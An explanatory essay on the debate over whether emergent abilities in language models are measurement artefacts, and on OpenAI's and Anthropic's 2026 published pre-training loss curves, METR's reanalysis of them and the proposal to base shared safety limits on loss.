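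Schaeffer went further in *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), a podcast interview that the AI company Imbue published in September. Asked about the paper, he said that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether abrupt changes come from the models or from the way researchers evaluate them. He thought that "maybe you can" get emergent abilities. His biggest takeaway was now that anyone who wants to predict a model's capabilities should consider how the model improves, how much test data there is and what the metric does. By then he and his two co-authors had helped write the 2024 paper on why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict.

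This concession was a clear retreat from what Schaeffer had told Stanford HAI, but the final paper had already made it in its limitations section.

### Surveys and textbooks

Summaries of the field from 2025 and 2026 usually cover the dispute in only a few sentences. A typical example is *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). Its literature review first mentions the fear that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, then credits the critics with showing that "some apparent emergences disappear with continuous metrics". The table compares this summary with six others.

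| Work | Account of the critique | State of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Berti and colleagues (survey, 2025, later revised) | Sharply critical of the GPT-3 evidence | Open |
| *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) | One hypothesis, with Du and colleagues' findings against it | Open |
| Hong and Hong (research paper, 2025) | "Foundational", but leaves room for real jumps | Partly settled |
| *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (research paper, 2026) | Some jumps may be measurement artefacts | Partly settled |
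| Reading-group slides on Schaeffer and colleagues (Stanford, March 2026) | Emergence is not real, according to the paper | Open, with doubts about the paper's relevance |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* (textbook, October 2026) | Emergent abilities "might be a mirage" | Open, with no later evidence |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* (survey, November 2026) | Metrics explain some cases but not all | Partly settled |

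None of the seven treats the dispute as over. The Stanford slides come closest, answering "Is this real?" with the critics' "no". But a later slide raises the question "Should we care?" and expresses doubt that many important abilities are smooth functions of the probability of each token. It also notes that sudden transitions are common in mathematics. For example, as the number of connections in a random graph grows, the probability that it contains a group of points all connected to one another can rise quite suddenly.

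Students who use *Agentic Large Language Models* get the 2022 definition, the critics' objection to it and a copy of their GPT-3 graph. Its section on emergence cites nothing published on the question after 2023, so students could easily think the dispute ended with the critics' objection.

Some summaries also misreport what the critics did. The critics replotted results using edit distance and the Brier score, but Hong and Hong, like the textbook, mistakenly list cross-entropy among the continuous metrics used. Hong and Hong also credit the critics with encouraging researchers to examine models' internal representations. The final paper contains no such advice, though it calls Michaud and colleagues' theory of separately learned subtasks worth more study.

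Berti and colleagues give the most detailed criticism. Besides objecting to the arithmetic graphs, they argue that the 2023 paper's BIG-Bench analysis set too strict a standard by requiring an emergence score above 100. For example, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5. They also report evidence for the other side from Sun and Wang (2025), who compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. However, combining many model families can hide jumps that happen at a different size in each, which weakens this evidence.

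Theorists have also continued to study emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* has a section on metrics and apparent jumps, but goes on to discuss mathematical models of emergence and its possible mechanisms.

### An agreement about "some"

Most of these writers accept that metrics explain some of the reported jumps, and several add that metrics don't explain all of them. In the Imbue interview, Schaeffer praised the Michelson–Morley experiment, which tested for the "aether" through which light was supposed to travel and helped to discredit it, but no single experiment produced the agreement here. The critics rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, Du and colleagues tracked exam scores during training, and Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks. These results can all be correct, because they concern different models and tasks.

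The two sides also began closer together than the headlines suggested, since Wei and colleagues had accepted in 2022 that scoring was part of the explanation. The larger change has been in how researchers support a claim of emergence. Du and colleagues rescored their exams under continuous metrics, and Hong and Hong tracked several continuous measures to answer the critique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends the same kind of check, but calls it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

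The agreement does not specify how many jumps "some" means. None of these works goes through Wei's list of 137 abilities to determine which ones scoring can explain, and Berti and colleagues note that most of the abilities remain untested for an internal mechanism. Two researchers could therefore accept the same sentence while one expects ten mirages and the other expects 120. The summaries also rely on many of the same papers, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

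## OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 loss figures

Companies rarely publish the losses of their commercial models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one, giving outsiders another chance to analyse a developer's figures on scale and ability. Within two weeks METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reanalysed the figures, and Anthropic had replied with a loss curve of its own.

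### Abilities at particular levels of loss

Pachocki argues that AI systems mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because text to which it assigns a high probability takes fewer bits to store. He therefore wants developers to track log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, and to base shared safety standards on it.

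The figures describe base models, models that have finished pre-training on text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning (RL), where developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI kept a fixed set of text from its own codebase out of training and measured the loss on it. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it tracks the models' perceived performance.

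overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels that Pachocki tied to particular models and abilities. The two middle columns convert each loss into the average (geometric mean) probability of the correct token and the number of bits needed to store a token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Bits per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
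|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects |

The loss changes in small steps while the last column goes from chatbot to original mathematics. Pachocki is making the same kind of claim as Du and colleagues, who reported a loss threshold for exam scores, but his evidence is weaker. He links the mathematics to one model's loss, not to a series of checkpoints, so nobody can tell whether the ability began at 0.76, 0.80 or somewhere between.

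### Which parts of the mirage argument apply

The critics' objection to harsh metrics doesn't apply to the loss, which is the kind of smooth measure they favoured. It does apply to "groundbreaking results in mathematics", which is one of the harshest metrics anyone could choose because a proof gets no credit unless every step is valid and nobody has found it before.

The point about small tests applies here too. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts at an open problem. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of solving it, while one that succeeds once in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. The first would appear unable to do original mathematics and the second would make headlines, although the success rate might have risen steadily through many models between them. The result depends as much on the number of attempts as on the model, so if OpenAI used more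 computation on open problems as its models improved, the apparent threshold partly reflects that increase.

This argument weakens the idea that 0.76 is a special level, but it doesn't make the mathematics less real. Wei's earlier reply to the critics is strongest here, because a mathematician wants a correct proof and has little use for 90 percent of one.

The critics' derivation also can't connect loss to ability here, because it starts from the loss on the answers to a task, while OpenAI measured the loss on code and the ability is in mathematics. Even a perfect forecast of the code loss would leave the second step, predicting ability from loss, undone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this objection when he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the graph's vertical axis, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity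 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Pachocki's claim about 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, which the 2023 critics never offered, but it is much vaguer than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. For that forecast, the company registered a pass rate on a known set of programming problems. "Transformative" has no scoring rule, so two people could look at the same model in 2027 and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

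### METR's two lines

METR published its reanalysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), two days after Pachocki's post. It plotted the losses of the 13 models against release date and fitted two straight segments, one on each side of a breakpoint in February 2026. OpenAI's unreleased model was left out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

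At those rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the just over three years before February 2026, then by about 0.12 in the nine months to November. These figures were new because Pachocki had mentioned a steep acceleration in 2026 without quantifying it.

The number is uncertain, however, because the fit had at most 13 points to determine the four quantities that define a two-segment line (a starting height, two slopes and the date of the break). METR's figure later became a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

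The earlier segment also fits the data before 2026 poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the fitted line falls over the whole period up to February. If the graph dates GPT-3.5 to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, that is a rate of about 0.28 a year, faster than in 2026. The loss then hardly changed, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. So the history looks like a drop, a long flat stretch with a dip for the larger GPT-4.5, and another drop. Leaving out GPT-3.5 would probably flatten the earlier line and make the acceleration look even larger.

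### Could the measurement have created the bend?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out text set is small.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a higher loss per token, 0.947. Without a correction, a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could look like the start of the flat stretch, and the bend in 2026 would look sharper than it should. But a tokenizer change in 2024 couldn't have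 produced the later fall.

Ord also objected to the choice of text, because recent models train on more code and so might improve faster on code than on everything else. Outsiders could test this on open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the losses of 19 open-weight base models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all of it newer than the models' training data, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so a measure based on code is probably not badly misleading.

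That is only partly reassuring. OpenAI used text from a single source, while each of Ivanov's mixtures combined three datasets, and the losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly. Nobody outside the company can check how typical that code is, or whether something very similar entered the training data of later models.

### A faster pace or a delayed catch-up?

If the bend is real, it could mean that OpenAI has found a faster way to improve its models and will keep improving them at that rate, or that several years of ordinary progress reached the public at once.

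The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the catch-up explanation and faults METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years before a model code-named Spud arrived in about March 2026, right at the bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw argues that OpenAI could then apply everything it had learned and use the computing capacity that had accumulated in the meantime, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. gw considers this the explanation to beat but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

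This explanation fits the long flat stretch well, and it changes what to expect next. METR's fitted line falls by about 0.05 a year on average from late 2022 to November 2026. From the model at 0.76, OpenAI would reach the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months at the 2026 rate, but in 15 to 20 months at the average rate. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, which would support the faster schedule. The graph can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same points up to November.

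Knowing the training compute would help explain the fall. If the models after February used far more of it, scale could explain much of the fall, but if they used about the same amount, the cause must be better methods or data. Raschka asked for a plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Release dates are a weak substitute because a company can hold back a finished model for months.

A disclosure from Anthropic suggests caution in assuming that compute is the explanation. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and in many cases far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That is at most a few hundred times the compute of GPT-3 175B. The disclosure shows that a developer can reach the frontier with less compute than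 outsiders had tended to assume, though it is not direct evidence about OpenAI.

It is also unclear why measured ability did not improve faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Two indexes that combine benchmark results, Epoch AI's and METR's own, kept to their earlier trends. On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models may have relied on the two sources of progress in different proportions at different times. On this view, better reasoning kept ability rising while the loss was flat, and a faster fall in loss later replaced some of that progress. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

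### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December through its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss and also scored well above Anthropic's best released model on a general measure of ability.

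Pachocki had proposed that each developer adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three drawbacks he sees in basing a limit on it.

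His main objection is that the loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. The evidence includes OpenAI's models, which Anthropic placed on a capability index called AECI.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss but scores 12 points below o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss falls by 0.028 and the score rises by 10 points. If that rate is a rough guide, the fall of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 should have added less than one point. Nearly all of o3's advantage must have come from something other than lower loss, most likely RL, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern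 on a smaller scale, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140 at about the same loss.

This is a serious problem for any claim that an ability appears at a given loss. Du and colleagues found that checkpoints with equal loss had about equal scores, but their models differed mainly in size and length of training. Once developers apply very different amounts of RL, models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. A statement like "original mathematics begins at 0.76" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the developer did after pre-training.

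The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can change the loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Even if a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only one correct token in every hundred, those tokens alone add 0.09 to its loss, slightly more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To stay within a limit, a developer could in principle make its model look worse this way without making it much less useful.

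The remaining drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a formula that predicts each open-weight model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent.

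Ivanov concludes that capping the loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to closed models. He is far from sure that it does. In practice, the slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers under a cap would move money and researchers from pre-training to RL.

### Can anyone compare the two curves?

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves can be compared, but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale could not be applied to Anthropic's models until someone tested both companies' models on the same text.

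Comparing the slopes of the two companies' loss curves can also mislead. If one company's test text is full of boilerplate that any model predicts easily, its loss has less room to fall, and a smaller yearly drop could reflect just as much progress. Comparing each company's loss with its own earlier trend is safer. METR did this after Kaplan's post and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

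A shared test would need text that no model had trained on. Ivanov collected text newer than all 19 models. Developers could do the same with their closed models, but they would have to rescore the old models every time the text changed. Outsiders would have to trust the results or get supervised access to the base models.

### What outsiders could check

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues could ask GPT-3 new questions and rescore LaMDA's recorded answers under another metric. In 2026 METR had a short list of average losses for models that OpenAI had selected, measured on text METR could not see. Customers could query many of the finished models, but reinforcement learning changes a model's token probabilities, so they couldn't infer the base model's loss from the answers.

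| Claim | What outsiders could do | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 | Refit the published figures | The test text and the base models, to confirm the figures |
| More compute, or better methods, caused the fall | Compare the dates with public statements | Training compute and the date each model finished training |
| Loss misses gains from RL | Compare losses with benchmark scores, and repeat the test on open models | Versions of the same closed model with more and less RL |
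| Groundbreaking mathematics began near 0.76 | Check the proofs | Earlier models' failed attempts, and the effort spent on each |
| Further transformative abilities will come at 0.68 to 0.70 | Nothing yet | A definition of "transformative" and a future model's loss |
| Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 | Compare the shapes of the two curves | A common test text |

The 2026 figures provide a continuous measure for a developer's best models over several generations, which the 2023 critics wanted but couldn't get. The critics had to assume that the loss fell smoothly, and could only point to scaling laws for support. OpenAI's figures show that a company's loss can stay almost flat for years and then drop, at least when plotted against time. The critics' formula is about compute, though, and OpenAI has not released the numbers needed to tell whether the loss also bends when plotted against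 compute.
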